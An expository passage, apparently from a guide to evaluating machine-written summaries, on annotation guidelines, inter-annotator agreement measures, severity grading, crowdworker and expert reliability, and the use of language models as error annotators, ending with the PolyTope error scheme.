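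A research report that people will act on is worth checking for both unmet requirements and errors. The grader finds the passage meant to meet each requirement, and an annotator checks that passage against the evidence. The requirement counts as met only if the passage has no major error. Under this rule, the invented summary would meet one requirement out of three.

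## Guidelines, annotators and agreement

An error count depends on the annotators as well as the text. If one annotator would mark twice as many errors as another in the same text, and each evaluates a different model, the difference between the annotators will look like a difference between the models. Evaluators limit this risk with written guidelines, a trial run, training, and a plan for measuring and settling disagreements.

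### Writing the guidelines

Annotators can seldom tell from a definition alone where a category ends, so each definition should come with a clear case, and a borderline case with a ruling on it. The examples below are invented but could appear in summaries of the classifier note.

| Category | Clear case | Borderline case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlength | "Overall, these results show how the classifier performed." | "Accuracy was 91% at hospital A and 78% at hospital B, so it was lower at hospital B." | Mark the last clause, because the figures already show the difference. |
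| Contradiction | "It reached 91% at both hospitals." | "The team used more than 10,000 scans." | Don't mark it. This is less precise than 12,000 but true. |
| Unclarity | "Various factors may affect performance." | "Accuracy was lower at hospital B." | Don't mark it. The claim is clear, and if the summary never gives the 78%, that is an omission. |
| Verbatim copying | "The drop may come from different scanners." | "91% at hospital A and 78% at hospital B" | Don't mark it. Rewording would not help the reader. |

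*Real-World Summarization*, a study of hotel highlights, gave annotators a definition of "misleading" that included the question of whether an attraction 10 km away is "close", but did not answer it. Two careful annotators could therefore follow the definition and mark different things. The researchers did decide not to count phrases such as "a local gem" as errors, because the highlights are supposed to be flattering.

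### Piloting, training and adjudication

In a pilot, two or more people annotate the same few texts with the draft guidelines and give a reason for each mark. The evaluator then reviews the disagreements and rewrites any rule that annotators reasonably read in different ways. Disagreements where one annotator overlooked something don't require a change to the guidelines.

Annotators who misread a rule in the same way will agree with one another. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students and crowdworkers on labelling the opinions in texts. It found systematic misreadings and concluded that parts of its guidelines were still ambiguous. To catch such errors, the evaluator can compare the pilot marks with an answer key for a few texts.

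In *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2025), four graduate students spent a week on 35 practice summaries of meetings. After the first 15, the researchers met each student and revised the guidelines, mainly the definition of omission. The students then annotated the other 20 under the revised guidelines. In the three-week main round, three students judged each summary without knowing which model had written it. The students gave reasons for their answers, and the researchers checked these every week for signs of misunderstanding. Each summary took 37 minutes on average.

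Each student worked through a single model's summaries in a given week, so a student who grew stricter over time would have found more errors in the later models' summaries. Mixing the models within each batch avoids this problem.

Practice texts should cover every kind of text in the main round. The physicians who corrected biomedical summaries for Salvi and colleagues practised in two rounds on eight summaries for each of the four kinds of reader, then met to reconcile their labels.

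Adjudication follows independent annotation: the annotators settle their differences by discussion, or a third person decides. The evaluator should keep the original marks for measuring agreement, because annotators who have just discussed their differences will agree even if the guidelines were poor.

A second pass over the marks is also worthwhile. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators review error marks on translated news without telling them whose marks they were. Translators who reviewed their own marks deleted about a tenth of them and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted 21% to 25% and added 55% to 59%. The main benefit was finding errors that the annotators had missed the first time.

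Reviewers can also be too trusting. The researchers planted false marks, each labelled as a major error, on words that no annotator had marked. On average, reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one reviewer left 79% unchanged. Planting a few false marks is an easy way to find reviewers who approve whatever they see.

### Measuring agreement

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that only 44 used human evaluation of them. In 33 of these, several people judged each summary, but only 12 papers reported how much the annotators agreed.

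The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators made the same choice. Suppose that two annotators each decide whether 100 sentences are unclear:

| | B marks it unclear | B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it unclear | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A doesn't | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They made the same choice for 10 + 70 = 80 sentences, so raw agreement is 80%. But they would often have matched by luck. Each marks 20% of the sentences. If they did so at random, both would mark a sentence 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both would pass it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room they filled:

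kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

By a common convention, values from 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair" and values above 0.8 "almost perfect".

Raw agreement overstates reliability most when errors are rare, as they are in good text. If two annotators check 100 sentences, both mark the same 2, and each marks 4 that the other does not, their raw agreement is 92%. Yet they agree on only 2 of the 10 sentences that either of them marked, and kappa is 0.29.

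Kappa needs a fixed list of items, such as 100 sentences. When annotators are free to mark any stretch of words, there is no natural count of the spans that both left unmarked. Evaluators therefore use an overlap score called F1:

F1 = 2 × (amount that both marked) / (amount that A marked + amount that B marked)

For the 100 sentences, this gives 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 0.5. For free spans, the result depends on what counts as a match. Suppose one annotator marks "It reached 91% at both hospitals" and another marks only "both hospitals". They found the same error, but their spans of six and two words have only two words in common, so F1 counted in words is 2 × 2 / (6 + 2) = 0.5. If any overlap counts as a match, F1 is 1. Reports should give the matching rule along with the score.

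Even professionals' error marks show low overlap. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared separate rounds of expert error marks on the same translations. F1 was 0.51 when any overlap counted as a match and 0.43 when measured by shared characters.

Researchers often treat 0.667 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the agreement on translation scores in that study was below it. Almaghout and colleagues doubt that the threshold is realistic for detailed error marking and call for research on thresholds that account for factors such as text length. Until then, it is more useful to compare an agreement score with those from studies that used the same unit and a similar text than with the threshold.

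Human scores for translations into Egyptian Arabic agreed at above 0.90. However, about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions were to score any translation in the wrong variety zero. The annotators clearly recognised this fault, but the figure is weak evidence that they would agree about subtler ones.

### Texts, sentences and spans

Annotators' scores tend to vary less when each judgment covers a smaller unit of text. Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of scoring how faithful 120 long summaries were to their sources. Annotators either rated the whole summary or judged whether each clause was faithful, and the researchers averaged the yes-or-no answers. The table shows the typical standard deviation among three annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

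| Material | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with long copied runs blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the writers in the same order, so the gain was in precision. Some of that gain is probably arithmetic, since changing one answer barely moves an average of many yes-or-no answers. The whole-summary ratings for the stories also came from an earlier study. But clause-by-clause answers also show where the error is.

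The best unit to annotate depends on the text, and a pilot can identify it. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, found that sentences in hospital summaries contained too much information for a single label, while automatically extracted medical terms were too fine and often incomplete. The researchers therefore highlighted the units by hand, about 27 per summary, such as a diagnosis, a treatment or "plans to follow up". Six clinicians then labelled each unit with the help of a decision tree. Fixing the units in advance prevented disagreement about where an error began or ended, but the clinicians could not mark anything outside the highlights, so this method would not work for finding filler.

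If annotators choose their own spans, the guidelines should specify how exact the spans need to be. The instructions in *Error Span Annotation* let annotators highlight a single word or the rough area of the error. Marking a rough area is faster, but it makes character-level F1 almost meaningless.

Annotation works best when annotators judge overlength on the whole text, contradiction on single claims, and unclarity and verbatim copying on spans.

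The more categories annotators have to choose from, the more ways they have to disagree. In the translation study, F1 fell from 0.51 for any overlapping mark to 0.37 for marks that both annotators called a mistranslation and 0.19 for marks that both called "awkward". If an evaluator only needs to know the number and severity of errors, annotators can leave out the categories, as in *Error Span Annotation*. If the categories matter, annotators can either label each span once per repair, as suggested earlier, or answer a separate yes-or-no question about the text for each category. Separate questions let annotators record several faults without choosing between labels, but they don't show where the faults are.

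### Severity grades

Annotators can grade severity more consistently if each grade has its own test question:

| Grade | Test | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Is this only a matter of the annotator's taste? | "It reached 91%", where the annotator would have preferred "achieved" |
| Minor | Would the reader still draw the same conclusions? | The empty closing sentence |
| Major | Would the reader believe something false about a main point, or fail to understand it? | "91% at both hospitals" in a newsletter |
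| Critical | Could someone who acts on the text cause serious harm? | The same claim in advice to doctors at hospital B |

The neutral grade comes from Freitag and colleagues, who used it to let translators record an opinion without affecting the score. They dropped the critical grade because it depends on the application and because they expected annotators of general text to have trouble distinguishing it from major. Minor and major are therefore enough for a general comparison of models. A critical grade makes sense when the evaluator knows who will use the text and for what.

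Tests of an error's impact should refer to consequences in the reader's own situation. In the hotel study, the researchers asked what a customer would do about the error. An error had low impact if the customer was unlikely to complain, medium if the customer might complain without asking for compensation, and high if the customer would probably want compensation or the company's reputation was at risk. Of the 60 marks they examined, 13 had low impact, 13 medium and 2 high, and the other 32 were not errors.

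The clinicians in Adams's study called an error critical if it could harm the patient's present or future treatment. They gave this grade to 57% of the incorrect details but only 37% of the cases in which the summary left out important information about something it mentioned. Their reasons were highly specific to the patient, and the difference between minor and critical errors was very subtle, even with examples. In the translation study, annotators agreed less on minor errors (0.33) than on major ones (0.45). Evaluators who weight errors by grade when computing a score should take this uncertainty into account.

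### Crowdworkers, trained annotators and experts

The hotel study is a reason to be cautious about cheap annotation even when researchers take most of the usual precautions. The researchers ran three pilots, admitted only native English speakers with good approval records, and separated long hotel descriptions from short ones. They paid £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour for passing two attention checks. One check paired a hotel in Dubai with a highlight describing views across the Hudson River.

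Only 24% of the 124 crowdworkers passed. Many also marked too much, and when experts in the company reviewed 20 marks for each of the three error types, slightly over half contained no actual error. Two people annotated each of the 496 highlights, and their marks overlapped little:

| Hotel descriptions | F1 for overlapping marks | F1 when the category also had to match |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.34 | 0.20 |
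| Shorter | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The researchers suspect that the length of the source caused the problem. Annotators who could not quickly find a piece of information in the description marked it as an error, although the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. These false marks were more common for longer descriptions, but annotators' marks overlapped less for shorter ones, so length can't be the whole explanation. After spending almost £800, the researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and possibly subjective judgments. Language models did no better at matching the human marks.

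Crowdworkers can also mark too few errors. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups' judgments of whether 96 summaries of short stories were faithful. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, approved 97% of the summaries, freelancers hired individually through Upwork approved 64%, and the researchers themselves approved 45%. The choice of judges thus changed the model's apparent accuracy by more than most models differ from one another.

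Trained annotators are a reasonable default for marking repetition, padding, copying and contradictions of a readable source. Technical sources and severity grades with real consequences require experts. The intended readers are the best annotators for unclarity, whether or not they are experts.

### Whole documents or samples

Judging every clause of a long text is expensive, so Krishna and colleagues tested having annotators judge only some of them. Rankings of summaries based on a random half of the clauses had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. But the annotators' scores spread 30% to 40% more widely. For the biomedical papers, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer was less consistent than rating the whole summary. Giving each annotator a different random selection worked better than giving all of them the same one.

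Sampling works best when errors are common, as they were in those summaries. If a report has two contradictions in 100 sentences, a random half of the sentences will miss both about a quarter of the time. Sampling is also unsuitable for faults that involve distant passages, such as repetition across chapters. For long reports, evaluators can have someone read the whole text for repetition and self-contradiction, then sample claims to check against the sources.

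Highlighting the relevant parts of the source made little difference to annotators' speed or accuracy in *LongEval*. Annotators looked for planted errors in 100 clauses. With software highlights, they were 92% accurate and took a median of 48 seconds per clause. Without highlights, they were 93% accurate and took 41 seconds. Highlights did speed up the first five clauses, before annotators knew the story. Annotators reported that highlights were most useful when the summary was correct or nearly copied, and most said they had to read the whole source.

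*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) still highlighted source text for annotators, marking the quarter of sentences most similar to the claim they were checking, and the annotators reached substantial agreement. But if the highlights leave out the passage that contradicts a claim, annotators who rely on them can agree on the wrong answer.

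### What a single round of annotation misses

Annotators can agree almost perfectly and still miss errors together. Subbiah and colleagues compared three ways of annotating their 96 summaries, which came from models that are now old:

- Three freelancers judged every sentence. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their differences until they agreed.
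- Three other freelancers read a list of possible errors drafted by GPT-4, responded to each one, and then judged the summary.

The researchers removed false alarms from the third method, then combined the results, which gave 60 unfaithful summaries. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Found by this method alone |
|---|---|---|
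| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 4 |
| Freelancers, with GPT-4's list | 50 | 6 |

The freelancers who judged every sentence had a kappa of 0.85 but missed 25 of the 60. The researchers missed 11 that the freelancers had found, and all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries before discussion. People found the most errors with the list from GPT-4, but it also led them to reject 15 accurate summaries. Only this method caught the error in a summary that had the same man rejecting and insulting the main character, when in the story one man rejects her and his husband insults her.

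No single method is fully accurate, and the merged list may also be incomplete. Two separate passes allow a rough estimate of the total, including errors that both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number that appear in both. The sentence-by-sentence freelancers found 35 unfaithful summaries, the researchers found 43, and 24 were in both groups, so the estimated total is 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63. The formula assumes that the passes are independent, but an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for others, so the true number is probably higher.

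### When disagreement is information

The four failures differ in how much judgment they require. Annotators can settle a contradiction by pointing to a passage in the source. For *LongNovel* (2026), two researchers annotated summaries of long novels and reached a kappa of 0.82 for errors of time and 1.00 for wrong numbers, relations and causes. Most disagreements about contradictions probably arise because one annotator missed the passage.

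Overlength is partly objective because words can be counted, but whether a true detail is unnecessary depends on the reader. In the meeting study, agreement was 0.81 for repetition and 0.79 for irrelevant content.

Unclarity usually leaves the most room for disagreement, because it depends on what the reader knows. In the same study, agreement was lowest for language errors (0.73), which include ambiguous wording, and for structure (0.75). But agreement on incoherence was 0.82, so a precise definition can offset some of the subjectivity.

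Software can highlight the same copied text for every annotator. Annotators can then disagree only about whether the task called for rewording, which the guidelines should settle.

Disagreement between annotators is informative when they understood the rule, read carefully and still experienced the text differently, but it is noise when it comes from carelessness or a vague rule. If four of ten intended readers can't tell what a sentence claims, the result to report is 40%, which a majority vote would discard. In an earlier round of the hotel study, 30 people judged each highlight. The researchers removed those who had failed an attention check and kept the percentage of the rest who saw an error, instead of reducing the judgments to a single verdict.

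When two annotators disagree, the evaluator can tell an oversight from a difference in judgment by showing each annotator the other's reason. If one of them withdraws their answer at once, the disagreement came from an oversight. If both stand by their answers and neither has broken a rule, the evaluator should record both.

Majority voting does not suit contradictions, because one annotator who can point to the conflicting passage is right even if two others saw nothing wrong. *STORYSUMM* counted an error only if at least two of the three freelancers marked the sentence, so it may have discarded errors that one careful reader had found.

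## Language models as annotators

A language model can apply an error taxonomy to a short text in seconds and for less than a cent. Whether its marks can replace human ones depends on the kind of error, the wording of the prompt and the quality of the human annotators.

### Giving a model the taxonomy

The evaluator puts the guidelines, the source and the machine-written text into one prompt and asks for a list of errors. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, required three fields for each error. For the invented summary of the classifier note, one entry could be:

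- Reason: the note gives 78% for hospital B.
- Text: "both hospitals"
- Category: contradiction

Software can force the model's output into this format, so that a program can count the entries.

Language models have trouble marking exactly where an error is in a text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three methods. A model can copy out the whole text with tags around the errors, but models tend to correct typos as they copy, and then the copy no longer matches the original. It can give the positions of the first and last characters, but models count characters badly. Or it can quote the erroneous words, which is ambiguous if they occur more than once. Tagging was the most reliable method, and quoting was nearly as reliable with much less output. In the translation study by Almaghout and colleagues, at least 80% of the positions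 that four models gave didn't match the words they had quoted, so the researchers ignored the positions and used a program to search for the words.

The prompt also affects which errors a model marks. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines, the overlap between Llama 3.3's marks and their own fell from 0.20 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Adding five worked examples helped Llama and hurt DeepSeek. Asking Llama to reason step by step reduced its marks from 2.4 to 0.8 per text, because it dropped an error whenever it found an argument against marking it.

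### Models against crowdworkers

Kasner and colleagues compared six models with people on three tasks: marking errors in 1,200 short reports on weather, phones and football, marking errors in 2,854 translations, and marking propaganda techniques in 100 news articles. The published collection has more than 40,000 human and model marks.

On the short reports, the three best models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) mostly agreed with crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with one another. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini. On the propaganda task, which had 18 categories and expert annotators, the best model scored only 0.16 on an agreement measure, compared with 0.31 for the experts.

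Matching the crowdworkers was not a high standard, however. They had all passed a qualification test, but only 45.3% of the 108 crowdworker marks that the researchers checked were correct. Of 216 model marks, 49.5% were fully correct, and the figure was 56.4% for models that reason before answering. The samples aren't quite comparable, since the models' marks included the difficult propaganda task. Models and people also found different errors. Even the correct model marks shared only 24% of their characters with human marks of the same category.

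Many of the models' wrong marks were on real errors but had the wrong category, such as a contradiction labelled as incoherence. Others were on harmless details, such as rounded figures. Some came from misreading the source, as when a model claimed that the data had no wind speeds when it did. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error and then explained that the passage was accurate.

### Too many marks or too few

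The hotel study, *Real-World Summarization*, used a similar method but got worse results. This table shows how many errors each annotator marked in the same highlights:

| Annotator | Longer hotel descriptions | Shorter hotel descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First group of crowdworkers | 176 | 144 |
| Second group of crowdworkers | 154 | 161 |
| GPT-4o | 258 | 298 |
| Gemma 3 | 85 | 93 |

GPT-4o often gave nonsensical reasons for its marks. The marks of o3-mini were accurate, but it made very few. The models made more marks when the researchers told them to be more lenient and showed them a correct highlight.

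The simplest check, the share of a highlight's words that also occur in the hotel description, did better. It correlated at 0.63 with the share of people who saw no invented content. But a highlight copied word for word would get a perfect score, so this measure can't be used where copying is a fault.

### A finer taxonomy in the prompt

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) compared models with more careful annotators. Two full-time specialists checked each of 192 conversation summaries for ten kinds of error, and the researchers resolved their disagreements. The models then judged the summaries sentence by sentence. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty summaries that a model flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

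| What the model had to detect | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any distorted or invented content, with a basic definition | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| The same, with the detailed taxonomy | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| A turn of the conversation missing from the summary | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| A remark credited to the wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% |

The detailed taxonomy raised scores by only one to three points, or two to four when the researchers scored single sentences. It lowered the summary score of an older model, Llama 3.1. The comparison favored the taxonomy over the basic definition, because the specialists had used the same categories.

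"Changed meaning" covers exaggeration, questions turned into statements, and misread idioms. Changing "may come from different scanners" to "comes from different scanners" in a summary of the classifier note would be an example. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models are more lenient about such changes than their annotators, who marked them rather strictly.

These results are compatible because the studies compared models with different kinds of annotators. A model that is wrong half the time can match crowdworkers who are also wrong half the time, but it will do less well against specialists whose labels have been checked. Many of the crowdworkers' marks in the hotel study were wrong, so even a perfect model would have overlapped poorly with them. The number of marks also depends on the text. o3-mini did well on weather reports but marked too little in hotel advertising, where some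 exaggeration is allowed.

### Tests with newer models

All the models in these comparisons are now old. Tests from 2026 show a large improvement on some tasks. They also show that part of the earlier disagreement may have come from the prompts.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 judge whether a model solving math word problems had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers of eleven languages judged the same solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude on whether the final answer was right (a kappa of 0.93), but hardly better than chance on whether this failure had occurred (0.09).

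A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66, so people could apply the category consistently. When Beesetty gave Claude the human instructions word for word, Claude's agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same solutions, excluding those Claude called unclear. The original prompt had a broader definition and told the model to look for evidence of every kind of failure, whereas people had seen an example and answered a single yes-or-no question. Beesetty can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

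Half of the failures in that study had evidence for more than one category, and a program gave each failure the first category that fitted. Swapping two categories in the program's order changed the most common failure for eleven of the twelve models tested. Results from a checklist with a fixed order, like the one suggested earlier for human annotators, also depend on that order. It is safer to have the model record every category that fits and let a program apply the order afterwards, because the evaluator can then check whether another order would change the result.

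Concrete requirements are easier to judge. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 decisions about individual rubric items.

Newer models still mark too much on some tasks and too little on others. For *JuICE* (2026), models had to pick out the sentences with errors about particular cultures:

| Model | Share of erroneous sentences it found | Share of its marks that were right |
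|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 77% |

All three were about 85% accurate, but the figures imply that about 18% of the sentences had errors, so a model that marked nothing would have been 82% accurate. In contrast, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports that a panel of models of the same generation found 97.4% of the errors that a human translator had marked in English versions of Pali texts. However, more than a third of the passages the panel flagged were fine, and it found 170 minor errors compared with the translator's 99, so such a panel is useful for choosing what a person should check but not for counting errors.

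Almaghout and colleagues also found that their four models agreed with human annotators less on minor errors (0.12 to 0.17, against 0.33 between people) than on major ones (0.31 to 0.43, against 0.45). The models gave high scores to the translations into the wrong variety of Arabic, which people had scored zero. Three of the four models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, so these figures may understate what they can do.

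*BenGER* (2026) applied a stricter test to the grading of answers to German legal questions. The test leaves out one human grader at a time and checks whether the model or that grader is closer to the remaining graders. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed on one set of answers and failed on the other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on both. With only five graders, one changed result could change whether a model passed. *METC* (2026) used a simpler task, judging the labels on short grammar corrections, and found that models agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time and people agreed with one another about 65% of the time.

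The 2025 error rates are therefore out of date, but models from mid-2026 still mark unevenly and have trouble with small errors. Each new task still needs a human check.

### How length affects human and model judgments

Ratings show another difference between models and people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assumed that a model's score for an answer has two parts:

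model score = β × human score + γ × features of the answer

The features include length, tone and formatting. All six models tested had a negative γ for length, meaning they scored long answers lower than people's opinion of those answers would predict. This held on 2,780 rated answers and on 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where the models also gave more weight to bold text and less to creativity than people did.

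This can still be consistent with the earlier evidence that model annotators tend to choose the longer summary, if people favour length even more than models do. In that case, removing the effect of length from a model's scores can move them further from human votes. That shift is desirable when evaluating overlength if the votes reward padding.

For technical questions, Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences between models and people, though the smaller sample made differences harder to detect. They also used 20 to 320 human labels to adjust the models' scores, which brought the scores closer to human ratings even without information about length or style.

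### Letting a model invent the categories

Some tools have a model write the taxonomy as well as apply it. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* does this in two steps. The model first describes the main problem with each faulty output in its own words. It then goes through these descriptions one by one, adding each to an existing category or starting a new one.

The researchers had described and grouped the problems in 297 outputs themselves. The best models gave the same explanation as the researchers about two thirds of the time, as judged by another model. GPT-4o's match rate ranged from 94% for turning pizza orders into structured data to 19% for questions from a lifestyle forum. Some mismatches were not mistakes. In one, the researcher had written that the answer stopped at the length limit, and the model wrote that it was incomplete.

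The categories matched less well. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping, the three models tested scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on these outputs. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial data made by rephrasing a fixed list of problems. Real problems don't divide as clearly into groups, and two people would probably group them differently too.

*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool that also reports how common each problem is. It uses language models to criticise each output, group the criticisms and link each one to one or more categories. For Mixtral 8x7B's answers to technical support questions, the two most common problems were "Omission of necessary details or steps" (36.3%) and "Lack of specificity and completeness in responses" (31.2%), which overlap heavily. The tool produced a different list for Phi-4, so the two models' percentages can't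 be compared category by category. Twelve practitioners tried the tool and rated it 4.25 out of 5 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness, but the paper doesn't compare its categories with human ones.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) caps the number of categories a model can invent and tells it to avoid overlap, but a person still has to check that the categories don't overlap. Invented categories work best as a first draft that someone edits and finalizes before any counting starts. CLEAR has a mode for this, in which the user supplies the list and every output is judged against it.

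### Choosing the instrument

The evidence suggests this division of labour for the four failures:

| Failure | Instrument | Check against human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Overlength | A program counts words and finds exact repeats. A model can suggest reworded repeats and filler. A person decides which facts the reader needs. | Would people delete the passages the model marks, and does it miss others they would delete? |
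| Contradiction | A model quotes the claim and the conflicting passage, and a person confirms the conflict. | What share of the errors that experts agreed on does the model find, for major and minor errors separately? |
| Unclarity | The intended readers judge. A model can suggest passages to test. | Do readers fail to answer the question the model wrote, and can they answer it where the model saw no problem? |
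| Verbatim copying | A program finds the copied runs. A person, or a model that has passed the check, decides whether the task called for rewording. | Does the model make the same decision as people on the same runs? |

When a model looks for unclear passages, the prompt should leave out the source, for the same reason that human annotators should mark unclear passages before opening the source. To find omissions, the model needs a list of key facts.

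For the check, two people independently mark a sample of texts from every system in the comparison and settle their differences. The model gets the same instructions. The evaluator compares the model's agreement with each person to the agreement between the two people, category by category, because a single figure for all categories could hide a failure in one such as "changed meaning". The evaluator has to repeat the check whenever the prompt or the model changes.

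The annotating model should also come from a different developer than the systems it judges. In Beesetty's study, Claude Sonnet 5 judged its own solutions as well as those of eleven other models. Only 10.9% of its failures showed evidence for more than one category, compared with at least 30.5% of the failures of every other model. Its mistakes may have been clearer, or it may have judged them differently, and the study can't separate these explanations.

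Models and people can also share the work. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which annotators who started from a model's marks recorded 1.6 errors per passage, compared with 0.5 without them. Skipping the passages in which the model saw no errors cut the cost by 24%. People may accept whatever the model suggests, so the earlier advice about planting false marks also applies. Having someone mark a sample of the texts from scratch helps too.

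## Turning error counts into a comparison of models

Two evaluators can use the same error marks and disagree about which model is better. Suppose annotators have marked errors in texts that two invented models, A and B, wrote about the same sources. A's texts average 300 words and B's 150. The table gives the average number of errors per text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlength | 1.2 | 0.2 |
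| Contradiction | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Unclarity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Verbatim copying | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Total per text** | **2.6** | **1.8** |
| **Total per 100 words** | **0.87** | **1.2** |
| **Total per text, counting each contradiction as ten errors** | **5.3** | **6.3** |

B does better on the plain total, and A does better on the other two. All three calculations are correct, so the evaluator has to choose the one that fits the purpose of the comparison.

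Comparing models by total errors per text suits tasks in which every text has the same purpose, such as summarising one document for one reader. An editor who corrects each summary before publication would prefer model B, whose summaries need an average of 1.8 corrections instead of 2.6.

The rate per 100 words is useful when tasks call for texts of different lengths, or when comparing a result with a published rate. An evaluator who uses it assumes that the extra words are worth having. If A's 300 words convey eight key facts and B's 150 convey four, A makes fewer errors per fact (0.33 against 0.45). If both convey four, A makes more errors per fact (0.65 against 0.45), and its lower rate per 100 words comes only from its longer texts.

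Dividing by length can even reward overlength. Suppose A adds 200 words of filler to every text and annotators mark the filler in each text as a single span. A's error count rises from 2.6 to 3.6 per text, but its rate falls from 0.87 to 0.72 per 100 words. Evaluators who use rates should therefore report overlength separately, as the share of words annotators marked as unnecessary.

The weighted total suits readers who will act on the text without opening the source, as in medicine or law. The evaluator should set the weight before seeing the results. In this example, A and B tie at 3.8 if a contradiction counts five times, and B does better at any lower weight.

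Evidence from translation supports using raw error counts. In *Error Span Annotation*, annotators' overall scores correlated more closely with the number of errors in a passage than with that number divided by the passage's length. This may not hold for summaries, because one model's summary can easily be twice as long as another's, while translations of the same passage are usually about equally long.

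### Giving every model the same conditions

Every model should get the same sources and prompt. The evaluator then hides the model names so that annotators can't favour a developer, and shuffles the texts so that if annotators grow stricter, the change doesn't fall mainly on one model.

It also helps if one annotator marks all the models' texts about a given source. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese, counting a human translation as a system in each case. Three translators marked every text. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the marks, and checked how often all the pairs of systems that differed significantly in one study were in the same order in a second. For German,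 giving one annotator all the translations of a document roughly doubled that probability compared with assigning translations at random.

Having the same annotator mark every model's text about a source helps because annotators differ in strictness, and an error that one calls minor may be major to another. A strict annotator then affects all the models equally. Evaluators who can't arrange this can convert each annotator's scores to z-scores by subtracting that annotator's average and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. In simulations, this helped most when texts had been poorly assigned to annotators.

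With a fixed budget, Riley and colleagues got more stable rankings from marking each text once than from marking half as many texts twice. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found the same for ratings of coherence and repetition in summaries.

A single round of annotation misses many errors, but this does little harm to a ranking if annotators miss the same share in every model's texts. However, crowdworkers missed more false statements in assertive texts than in hesitant ones, so a model that writes assertively could rank too high. Marking a sample of each model's texts twice shows whether the share of missed errors differs between models.

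### PolyTope

PolyTope, the summarisation scheme that Huang and colleagues adapted from MQM in 2020, shows the whole path from marks to a ranking. It has eight types of error:

| Group | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition | Irrelevant material from the source |
| | Omission | A missing key point |
| | Inaccuracy Intrinsic | Source content that the summary misrepresents |
| | Inaccuracy Extrinsic | False content that is not in the source |
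| | Positive-Negative Aspect | A reversed meaning, such as "don't push" for "push" |
| Fluency | Word Order | Words in the wrong order |
| | Word Form | Errors of tense, agreement and the like |
| | Duplication | Unnecessary repetition |

The annotator selects the faulty words, chooses a type, and records which part of the sentence is wrong. The eight options are subject, object, predicate, number or time, place or name, attribute, function word and whole sentence. The software then looks up the severity in a fixed table. For example, omitting a whole sentence that matters is critical, adding an irrelevant one is major, and a wrong word form is always minor.

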